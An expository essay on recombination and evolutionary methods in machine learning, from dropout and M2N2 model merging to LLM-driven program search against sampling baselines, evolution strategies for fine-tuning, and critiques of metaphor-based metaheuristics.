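Developers have mostly stopped using dropout in the main training of large language models. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace the decline from a drop rate of 50 per cent in 2012, to 10 per cent in models such as GPT-2, to no reported dropout in Llama. They also trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters at different drop rates. Models without dropout did best on every measure of ability, beating even those that used it only in the first 35 per cent of training. A model that sees each text once has little chance to memorise it, so dropout makes learning harder without preventing much overfitting.

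The models trained without dropout were also easier to edit with one method for changing stored facts. The suggested reason is that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. Srivastava and colleagues had argued that making many copies of each unit would be a poor way to withstand dropout. Their claim is about copies of units rather than facts, and neither study counted copies directly.

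Dropout becomes useful again when training data run short and a model must be trained on the same text many times. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) examined masked diffusion models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words and cope unusually well with repeated data. It found that dropout or stronger weight decay gave ordinary language models similar gains. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that adding noise to the inputs or weights of ordinary models helped, but the diffusion models still did better.

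Weak weight decay probably explains much of the gap. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model on the same 100 million tokens, or pieces of text. With the usual weight decay, the ordinary model's loss was 3.88 and the word-filling model's was 3.60. With much stronger weight decay, the losses were 3.42 and 3.48. The word-filling model's figures are upper bounds, so a small gap means little. When an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters was also trained on texts with randomly hidden words, its loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that this method helps about as much as having 30 per cent more text. Random removal therefore gave a benefit that weight decay alone did not, but weight decay accounted for most of the improvement.

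Some developers use dropout for other reasons. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) skip whole layers at random, which saves computation. A simple version with a 10 per cent drop rate raised the loss of two small models by about 3 per cent. After tuning, the method matched or improved on the loss of ordinary training with up to 25 per cent less computation. The researchers recommend dropping later layers more often and lowering the rate as training goes on. The finished models also perform better when layers are removed to make them faster, which is close to the robustness one would expect from the genetic analogy. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), dropout in a later stage of training helped a small model keep its earlier abilities.

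### Why crossing two good networks can ruin both

Literal recombination has a problem that dropout avoids. Consider a network that should return the size of a number without its sign, so that 3 and −3 both give 3. It has two hidden units, and its answer is the sum of their outputs. One unit passes on $x$ if $x$ is positive and otherwise gives 0, and the other does the same for $-x$. Two parents can both solve the task with their units in opposite order:

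| Network | Unit 1 responds to | Unit 2 responds to | Answer for 3 | Answer for −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | $x$ | $-x$ | 3 | 3 |
| Parent B | $-x$ | $x$ | 3 | 3 |
| Unit 1 from A, unit 2 from B | $x$ | $x$ | 6 | 0 |
| Average of both parents' weights | nothing | nothing | 0 | 0 |

The two perfect parents produce two useless offspring. Hillis had a similar problem when crosses between regions of his grid produced networks that could not sort.

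A network with $D$ hidden layers of $n$ units can store the same function in $(n!)^D$ orders of its hidden units, as Uriot and Izzo (2020) explain in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*. Two layers of ten units already allow about 13 trillion orders. *Stitching for Neuroevolution* (2024) also notes that two networks may be difficult to match because they store the same feature with opposite signs, or have different structures with no obvious match between their layers.

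One remedy is to align the units before crossing, as chromosomes line up with their counterparts before they exchange genes. Uriot and Izzo run both networks on the same batch of inputs, match units whose outputs rise and fall together, and reorder one network accordingly. In the example, unit 1 of parent A always gives the same output as unit 2 of parent B. Once the program swaps B's units, any cross between the parents gives the right answer. On handwritten digits and small photographs, offspring of aligned networks kept what their parents had learned, and even had a lower validation loss. However, some units have no counterpart in the other network, so alignment may not fully solve the problem.

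NEAT, an older method that starts with very small networks and adds units over time, instead records each unit's origin and recombines only units with the same origin.

Networks fine-tuned from one ancestor largely avoid the problem, because they inherit its order. Let $\theta_0$ be the ancestor's weights, and let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the changes that fine-tuning made in two descendants. Averaging the descendants gives $\theta_0+\tfrac12(\Delta_A+\Delta_B)$. If the changes are small, the output $f$ varies almost in proportion to them:

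$$f\big(\theta_0+\tfrac12(\Delta_A+\Delta_B)\big)\approx\tfrac12 f(\theta_0+\Delta_A)+\tfrac12 f(\theta_0+\Delta_B)$$

The merged network therefore behaves roughly like the average of its parents, but only one network has to be run. Averaging also halves each parent's changes, which can weaken the skills it was meant to combine. If the parents have moved far from their common ancestor, the approximation fails.

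### M2N2: credit, mates and movable boundaries

Model merging combines trained networks into one without further gradient training. Hobbyists first adjusted the mixing proportions by hand, and researchers later used evolutionary algorithms to search for them, typically choosing one proportion for each layer. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), a paper from Sakana AI, presents a method called M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches) that also evolves the boundaries between the parts of the network that get different proportions.

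M2N2 keeps an archive of models. To make a new one, it picks parents A and B, a random split point $w_s$ in their list of weights, and a random mixing ratio $w_m$. The child is:

$$\text{concat}\Big(f_{w_m}\big(\theta_A^{<w_s},\theta_B^{<w_s}\big),\;f_{1-w_m}\big(\theta_A^{\ge w_s},\theta_B^{\ge w_s}\big)\Big)$$

The function $f$ blends two lists of weights, and "concat" joins the results end to end. If the part before the split is 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B, the part after it is 20 per cent A and 80 per cent B. At a ratio of 0 or 1, nothing is blended, and the method becomes the simple crossover that Hillis used. The child enters the archive if it outperforms the worst model there. Because later merges split the children again at new points, the final model can have many boundaries that nobody chose in advance.

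Repeated merging makes models more alike, so M2N2 also needs a way to preserve variety. It uses a form of resource sharing, in which models that succeed on the same training example split the credit. If $s(x_j\mid\theta_i)$ is model $i$'s score on example $j$, its fitness is:

$$F_i=\sum_j\frac{s(x_j\mid\theta_i)}{z_j+\epsilon}\,c_j,\qquad z_j=\sum_k s(x_j\mid\theta_k)$$

Here $c_j$ is the credit available for the example, which is 1 when answers are simply right or wrong, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

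The first parent is more likely to be a model with high fitness. M2N2 then chooses the second by its "attraction" to the first, which counts only examples where the second does better:

$$g(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\sum_j\frac{c_j}{z_j+\epsilon}\max\big(s(x_j\mid\theta_B)-s(x_j\mid\theta_A),\,0\big)$$

Suppose A answers questions 1 to 4 correctly, B answers 1 to 3, and C answers only question 5. Ignoring $\epsilon$, their fitness is 2.5, 1.5 and 1. If A is the first parent, B's attraction is 0 because it answers no question that A misses, while C's is 1. M2N2 therefore favors C as A's mate, although C is the weakest of the three models.

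### Crossover without variety

Abrantes and colleagues first evolved small networks to recognise handwritten digits, starting from random weights and using mutation as well as merging. An ordinary genetic algorithm did better with crossover than without it for roughly the first 12,000 steps, but the version with crossover then settled on a worse solution. Crossover had spread good parts quickly but left the population with too little variety to improve further.

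M2N2 reached a higher accuracy than the other merging methods. It also roughly matched CMA-ES, an established evolutionary method that adjusts the weights directly, in about 1 hour of computing instead of 15. To test the role of shared credit, Abrantes and colleagues replaced $z_j$ with $z_j^\alpha$, which removes the competition when $\alpha$ is 0. Less competition made early progress faster but the final result worse. Smaller archives had the same effect.

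The archive needed a useful kind of variety. MAP-Elites kept the best network for each combination of accuracy on odd and even digits, so it reserved places for networks that were bad at both. Its population became steadily more varied, but fewer of the training images were recognised by at least one network.

These networks had no common ancestor, which seems to contradict the ordering problem. A likely explanation is that random networks have no skills for crossover to destroy, and repeated merging soon makes the whole population related. The study compares an ordinary genetic algorithm with and without crossover but doesn't report the same comparison for M2N2, so it doesn't show how much of M2N2's advantage comes from recombination and how much from sharing the credit.

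The split point and the choice of mates hardly mattered in this experiment. In a second experiment, which used no mutation, each starting network could already recognize either digits 0 to 4 or digits 5 to 9. The split point was crucial there, and choosing mates by attraction also helped.

### Merging language and image models

The language-model experiment merged a specialist in mathematics with a specialist in shopping on a simulated website. Both came from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Each search made 1,000 evaluations, and the table gives test scores averaged over three runs:

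| Model | Mathematics | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without split point | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.1 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES, one ratio per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

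M2N2 had the best average, but in mathematics its model scored just over half as high as the specialist. A perfect combination would have averaged 81.6, and a user could get the same average by keeping both models and sending each question to the right one.

Abrantes and colleagues describe both attraction and the split point as crucial. The data don't support this for attraction, since removing it lowered the average by only 0.5 points, less than the variation between runs. The split point made a difference of 2.3 points, which is more likely to be real, although there were only three runs.

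In a third experiment, they merged four image generators derived from SDXL. One took Japanese prompts and the others mainly English ones. They kept the Japanese model's text encoder and merged only the parts that produce the image. M2N2's FID was 13.2, compared with 18.2 for the best original model and 13.5 for an earlier merge that used CMA-ES. Most of the improvement therefore came from merging itself and very little from M2N2's additions. The merged model also followed English prompts well, although the search had used only Japanese captions.

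Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that merging becomes impractical when fine-tuned models have diverged too far, and that no standard measure of compatibility exists. They suggest, but haven't tested, that models evolving together would stay compatible because a model that drifted too far would produce no useful offspring.

### Recombination against an opponent

Hamilton's theory explains sex by parasites that keep adapting to their hosts, but the data used in M2N2 and dropout don't change in response to the models. The mixability theory doesn't involve an adapting opponent either. M2N2's shared credit does favour rare abilities, much as Hamilton's parasites give rare hosts an advantage. But the language-model experiment fits Fisher and Muller's older argument better, because it combines two useful sets of changes that arose separately.

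The experiments with opponents covered so far show little about what recombination contributes. Hillis used recombination both with and without parasites, so his comparison can't isolate its effect. Cartlidge's sorting networks, Pagie and Mitchell's cellular automata, and Zaman and colleagues' digital organisms all evolved against opponents but without recombination. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* used NEAT, which does recombine networks, with evolving opponents, but it argues about the benefits of adding structure to networks rather than those of recombination.

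The closest test is Hamilton and colleagues' 1990 simulation, where sexual hosts nearly took over in one set of runs unless the recombination rate was zero. That result concerns which hosts survive, but a training procedure also needs its models to get better at a task. Srivastava and colleagues cite work from 2006 and 2010 on an adversarial relative of dropout, in which an adversary chose up to a fixed number of inputs to remove from models without hidden layers. In the earlier two-unit example, training against an adversary that could remove one unit would also give weights of 8 and 8. But the adversary only removes parts of a single model, so this involves no recombination.

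A direct test would run the same arms race with and without crossover, using equal amounts of computing, and test the resulting models against held-out opponents. It would also need a version that saves old models, because an engineer who can reload a lost type may not need crossover to recreate it.

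## Fixed objectives: evolution compared with plain sampling

The effect of recombination is hard to test when candidates are scored against an opponent, because every score shifts as the opponent changes. With a fixed objective, a score means the same thing throughout the search, so researchers can compare evolution directly with a method that doesn't use it. When language models write the programs, the simplest such method is to send the same prompt many times and keep the best program.

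### How language models evolve programs

FunSearch (Romera-Paredes et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) evolves one component of a fixed algorithm. A language model writes new versions of that component based on earlier ones, and the computer runs each version to score it. AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, can evolve entire programs.

A typical task is to place 26 circles in a unit square so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The program outputs a list of positions and radii, which a few lines of code can check. The best known total was 2.634 until AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586.

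Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *SHINKAEVOLVE*, describe an open-source system from Sakana AI that reached 2.63598 with only 150 programs. ShinkaEvolve makes each new program in four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the existing programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. One of several language models edits the parent, rewrites it, or combines it with another program.
3. If the new code is almost identical to existing code, a language model judges whether the difference matters. If it doesn't, the program is discarded without a test.
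4. The computer runs the program and records its score.

One of its rules for choosing parents favours programs that score well and have few offspring. If program $i$ has fitness $F_i$ and $N_i$ offspring, and $\tilde F$ is the median fitness, its chance of becoming the parent is proportional to:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(F_i-\tilde F)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+N_i}$$

A larger $\lambda$ increases the influence of fitness. A program with median fitness and no offspring has a weight of 0.5, while a much better program, whose first factor is 0.9, has a weight of only 0.15 once it has five offspring. The search therefore keeps selecting programs with few offspring.

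All three systems divide their programs into islands, subpopulations that evolve separately. In ShinkaEvolve, programs occasionally migrate between islands, but the best program on each island never does, so the islands are less likely to converge on one design. Islands serve the same purpose as a spatial grid, but they are a few large regions instead of many small neighbourhoods.

The archive of saved programs is the system's memory. The language model's weights don't change during the search, so earlier results can influence it only through the prompt. If the archive contained only near-copies of the current best program, the model would have little variety to draw on, so some systems use MAP-Elites to keep programs of different kinds.

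### Baselines without selection

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Plain sampling uses the same prompt every time and keeps the best program at the end. Sequential sampling writes programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt includes three programs and their scores, picked at random from the programs in the previous batch that ran without errors. A higher score doesn't make a program more likely to be picked. After ten batches, the method starts again from scratch.

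They tested the methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with \$20 of language model use per method and problem. The arrows show whether higher or lower is better:

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
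| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance ↓ | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions ↑ | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

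Plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against the need for selection than against the value of building on earlier programs. Even sequential sampling may involve some selection, because the language model receives the scores and can imitate the best of its three examples.

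Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs, and Gideoni and colleagues tuned some of its settings, so a careless setup probably doesn't explain the results. But they could run ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and several of the differences are tiny.

Changing the problem helped more than changing the search method. In the uncertainty inequality problem, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. The best value before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the table reached 0.3521 with functions built from four standard terms. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as the earlier one. None of the search methods could have made this change, because the scoring program fixed the form of the function.

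The prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as trying larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. It found its best packing in all three runs with those hints, but in only one of three with a prompt that just stated the problem. The same hints made both sampling methods slightly worse, perhaps because they were written to correct mistakes typical of ShinkaEvolve. Comparing systems that each use their own prompt may therefore measure differences between the prompts more than differences between the search methods.

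The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. With 50 programs each, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight out of ten optimisation problems from programming contests. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised evolutionary system, in six out of ten machine learning competitions, but plain sampling did so in only two.

In another test, the methods searched for procedures that answer mathematics competition questions using several calls to a small language model. Every method's chosen procedure was more than 10 percentage points less accurate on new questions than on those used to select it. None did as well as taking the most common of several answers, which lost only about 5 points. The searches had picked procedures that scored well by luck on a small test, much like the boat programs that Li and colleagues had to check over 20 games. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the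 most promising procedures on more questions before choosing one, plain sampling found a procedure about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

### Ablations that favour evolution

Lange and colleagues got a different result when they varied how ShinkaEvolve chose parent programs for circle packing. The worst version always used the original program as the parent, without feedback from earlier attempts. When the parent was always the best program so far, progress was fast at first, then stalled. With the rule that balances fitness against number of offspring, solutions kept improving and finished ahead. Discarding near-copies also helped substantially, although the extra check by a language model added little.

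In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) ran more detailed ablations on their own open-source system, using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model. They compared the full system with a basic evolutionary search and with repeated use of the original prompt and program. On packing 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's total of 2.93794. On 26 circles, the basic search needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. The full system also had the best single result on the other problems they tested, though not always the best average.

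The migration experiments covered only the 32-circle problem. When islands exchanged programs only with their two neighbours in a ring, the search beat AlphaEvolve. When every island exchanged programs with every other, the search did not beat AlphaEvolve and did only slightly better than with no migration. This result would be expected if islands work by slowing the spread of good programs without stopping it. Replacing the MAP-Elites archive with a simple list of the best programs also kept the search below AlphaEvolve's total.

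In another ablation, showing the language model two or three unrelated programs was enough to beat AlphaEvolve, but showing it only the parent's ancestors was not. Assumpção and colleagues regard this as a form of crossover, since the model can take an idea from one program and rewrite it to fit another. This avoids the usual problem with splicing, where a part stops working in a new program. However, sequential sampling also shows the model several earlier programs, so a system can have this benefit without selection or islands.

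The evidence for migration is weak because it comes from three runs per version on one problem. The winning margins are also small. The system's best packing of 32 circles scored 2.93957, less than 0.06 per cent above AlphaEvolve's. That counts as a success in mathematics, where any improvement sets a new record, but it is little evidence of how the methods would compare on other tasks.

### How both results can hold

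Across the studies, repeating the original prompt usually does worse than building on earlier programs. The results differ on how much selection, islands and archives add to that benefit. Neither set of ablations included sequential sampling, the method that did best against ShinkaEvolve.

The strength of the language model may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose a good program needs two separate ideas, and the model has a probability $q$ of adding either one in a single attempt. Sampling whole programs needs both ideas at once, which takes $1/q^2$ attempts on average. A search that keeps the first idea and then looks for the second takes $2/q$:

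| Chance of each idea, $q$ | Both at once | One after the other |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,500 attempts | 100 attempts |
| 20% | 25 attempts | 10 attempts |
| 50% | 4 attempts | 4 attempts |

Keeping partial progress therefore helps a weak model enormously but doesn't help one that is right half the time. This fits the studies, since Gideoni and colleagues ran their baselines with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than Qwen3-Coder-30B. The best method for a given problem can therefore change when a new model comes out.

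*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The system it describes, AlphaProof Nexus, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A complete proof is either right or wrong, so correctness alone gives selection no way to favour one unfinished proof over another. The evolutionary agent therefore keeps a shared population of unfinished proofs, which other language models rank by how promising they look. The agent can also send smaller steps to AlphaProof, a specialised proving system.

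This evolutionary agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave those nine problems to a basic agent without a shared population or AlphaProof. In the basic agent, independent copies of a language model each revised their own proof in response to Lean's error messages. It solved all nine. The evolutionary agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, but about half as cost-efficient on the others in the main comparison.

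Tsoukalas and colleagues built the more complex agent because, when they planned the project, simple agents still did poorly on competition problems. They credit newer language models and Lean's feedback for simple agents' improvement since then. With smaller models, the basic agent couldn't solve any of the nine problems. The comparison somewhat favours the evolutionary agent because it includes only problems that this agent had already solved. The basic agent never attempted the other 344 and might have solved some of them.

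*ProofEvolve* (2026) selects among unfinished proofs by which of their smaller goals Lean has accepted. This gives selection a reliable signal before a proof is complete, so it doesn't have to depend on a language model's opinion. The method also turns newly finished parts into patterns that later attempts can reuse, without changing the language model itself.

Budget and chance also account for some of the differences. In the table of nine problems, every method fell far short of AlphaEvolve's kissing number of 593, but AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. The results from a \$20 budget may therefore not carry over to problems that take many successive improvements. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in only one of three runs with the plain prompt, so the ranking of methods from a single run per problem could easily have been different.

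### A population that estimates a gradient

Evolution strategies apply a fixed objective to a network's weights instead of a program's code. Each step starts with one network, makes many slightly altered copies, scores them all, and moves the original towards the changes that scored well. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $R$ the score, $N$ the number of copies, and $\epsilon_i$ a list of random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, one for each weight. The update is:

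$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(\theta_t+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the random changes and $\alpha$ the size of the step. With a single weight and two copies, one changed by $+\sigma$ and the other by $-\sigma$, the sum divided by $N\sigma$ becomes:

$$\frac{R(\theta+\sigma)-R(\theta-\sigma)}{2\sigma}$$

This is the ordinary estimate of a slope from two nearby points. If $R=-\theta^2$, $\theta=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the two scores are −1.21 and −0.81, and the estimate is $-0.4/0.2=-2$, which equals the true slope.

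The same holds for any number of weights. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average score of randomly altered copies of $\theta$. The probability of drawing a particular altered network $u=\theta+\sigma\epsilon$ is proportional to $e^{-\lVert u-\theta\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$. The derivative of its logarithm with respect to $\theta$ is $(u-\theta)/\sigma^2=\epsilon/\sigma$, which gives:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

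The population is therefore a sample for estimating a gradient. The program discards every copy after each step, so none reproduces. Copies that score badly are as useful as good ones because they indicate which directions to avoid. The method needs no variety beyond the random noise, so it doesn't need islands or archives. Its practical advantages are that $R$ can be a simple pass or fail and that it doesn't require calculating a gradient through the network.

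Because an evolution strategy estimates a gradient, it should share the weaknesses of gradient training when two players compete. For the game $f(x,y)=xy$, its average update is exactly the gradient step that spiralled away from the solution, so switching both players from gradient descent to an evolution strategy would not stop the cycling.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of language models by scoring only 30 copies of the model per step. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The evolution strategy beat two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on every model they tried, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. So few scores may be enough to adjust billions of weights because a trained model can improve at such a task by changing in any of a great many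 directions, and a rough estimate can find one.

Reinforcement learning randomly varies the words of each answer, then has to estimate how much each word contributed to the score. An evolution strategy randomly varies the model's weights once and scores the whole answer, so long answers don't make it harder to assign credit.

The evolution strategy's lead was smaller in later work on other tasks. Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that it came close to GRPO on mathematics and reasoning with similar computing, but did not clearly beat it. Models trained with it also lost more of their earlier abilities. It changed many more weights than GRPO did, with a far larger total change. Noisy estimates are a plausible cause of these larger changes, because random errors alter even weights that have nothing to do with the task. Evolution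 strategies are thus a serious alternative for some fine-tuning, but their success doesn't show that a diverse population is useful.

### Optimisers named after animals

Evolution strategies have a clear mathematical description, but many other methods inspired by nature are harder to describe precisely. Since the 1980s, researchers have published hundreds of general search methods, known as metaheuristics, named after wolves, bats, fireflies, cuckoos, black holes and musical harmony. Kenneth Sörensen argued in 2015 that the metaphors hide how these methods work and make old ideas look new. In *A History of Metaheuristics* (2017), Sörensen, Sevaux and Glover call many of them useless and "best forgotten as quickly as possible".

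Detailed comparisons have since supported the charge for several well-known methods. Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo found nothing new in the grey wolf, firefly and bat algorithms. Cuckoo search is a reworded version of an existing evolution strategy, and harmony search is a special case of an evolution strategy. Black hole optimisation is a simplified form of particle swarm optimisation, an older method in which candidates move partly towards the best solution found so far.

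Such analyses take too long to repeat for every method. In *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*, Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024) instead measured the performance of 294 implementations on 24 standard mathematical functions. They ran each implementation 50 times on every function with 2, 5, 10 and 20 variables, for a total of 1,411,200 runs. Some were consistently worse than random guessing, which beat more than 30 per cent of the implementations on one function.

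Only 45 of the 294 ranked in the top three on any of the 96 combinations of function and number of variables, and 20 of those did so just once. The best overall was a version of CMA-ES, an established evolution strategy. The test doesn't measure whether a method is original. Cuckoo search did especially well, but it is a good old method with a new name. A poor result also doesn't necessarily mean that the idea behind a method is bad, because all the programs used default settings and some probably contained errors. Even so, the benchmark shows why anyone who proposes a new optimiser should compare it with random guessing, which is easy to do.

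Fister, Hozjan and colleagues (2026), in *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics*, tried to test for duplicate methods automatically. Their program records how one method's candidates move and what scores they reach. It then starts a second method from the same candidates and adjusts that method's settings to imitate the first as closely as possible. The two count as equivalent if their records differ by less than 1 per cent on a standard measure of similarity.

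The test correctly identified one pair. In simplified versions of the particle swarm and firefly methods, a candidate $x$ moves according to these two rules, where $g$ is the best solution so far and $\epsilon$ is random:

$$x'=(1-\beta)x+\beta g+\alpha(\epsilon-\tfrac12),\qquad x'=x+\beta(g-x)+\alpha(\epsilon-\tfrac12)$$

Multiplying out the brackets shows the rules are the same, and their measured similarity was 1. The original firefly method had an average similarity of only 0.21 to the simplified particle swarm. Fister and colleagues conclude that equivalence is hard to establish and that the critics' claims are too sweeping.

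However, their test is much stricter than the critics' claim, which is that these methods reuse the same ideas, not that they make identical moves. Even the original particle swarm reached an average similarity of only 0.976 to its simplified version, so the test would count them as two different methods. Fister and colleagues also used only one test function, a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. Their analysis of the formulas gives the critics some support, since four of the five movement rules they compared contain the same pull towards the best solution so far.

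Even so, metaphors have helped people find useful methods. Sörensen and colleagues themselves describe how researchers around 1960 turned simulations of natural evolution into optimisation tools, and how John Holland recognised the importance of populations and crossover in the 1970s. Vermetten and colleagues also count particle swarms and ant colonies as successes, and argue against dismissing a method because of how its inventors present it.

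Simulated annealing shows that a metaphor can suggest a useful method without being necessary to it. Its inventors took the idea from the way metal settles into a stable structure as it cools. The method sometimes accepts a worse solution, which helps it escape a local optimum, and does so less often as a "temperature" falls. Seven years later, a method called threshold accepting also allowed worse solutions and worked well without the analogy to physics.
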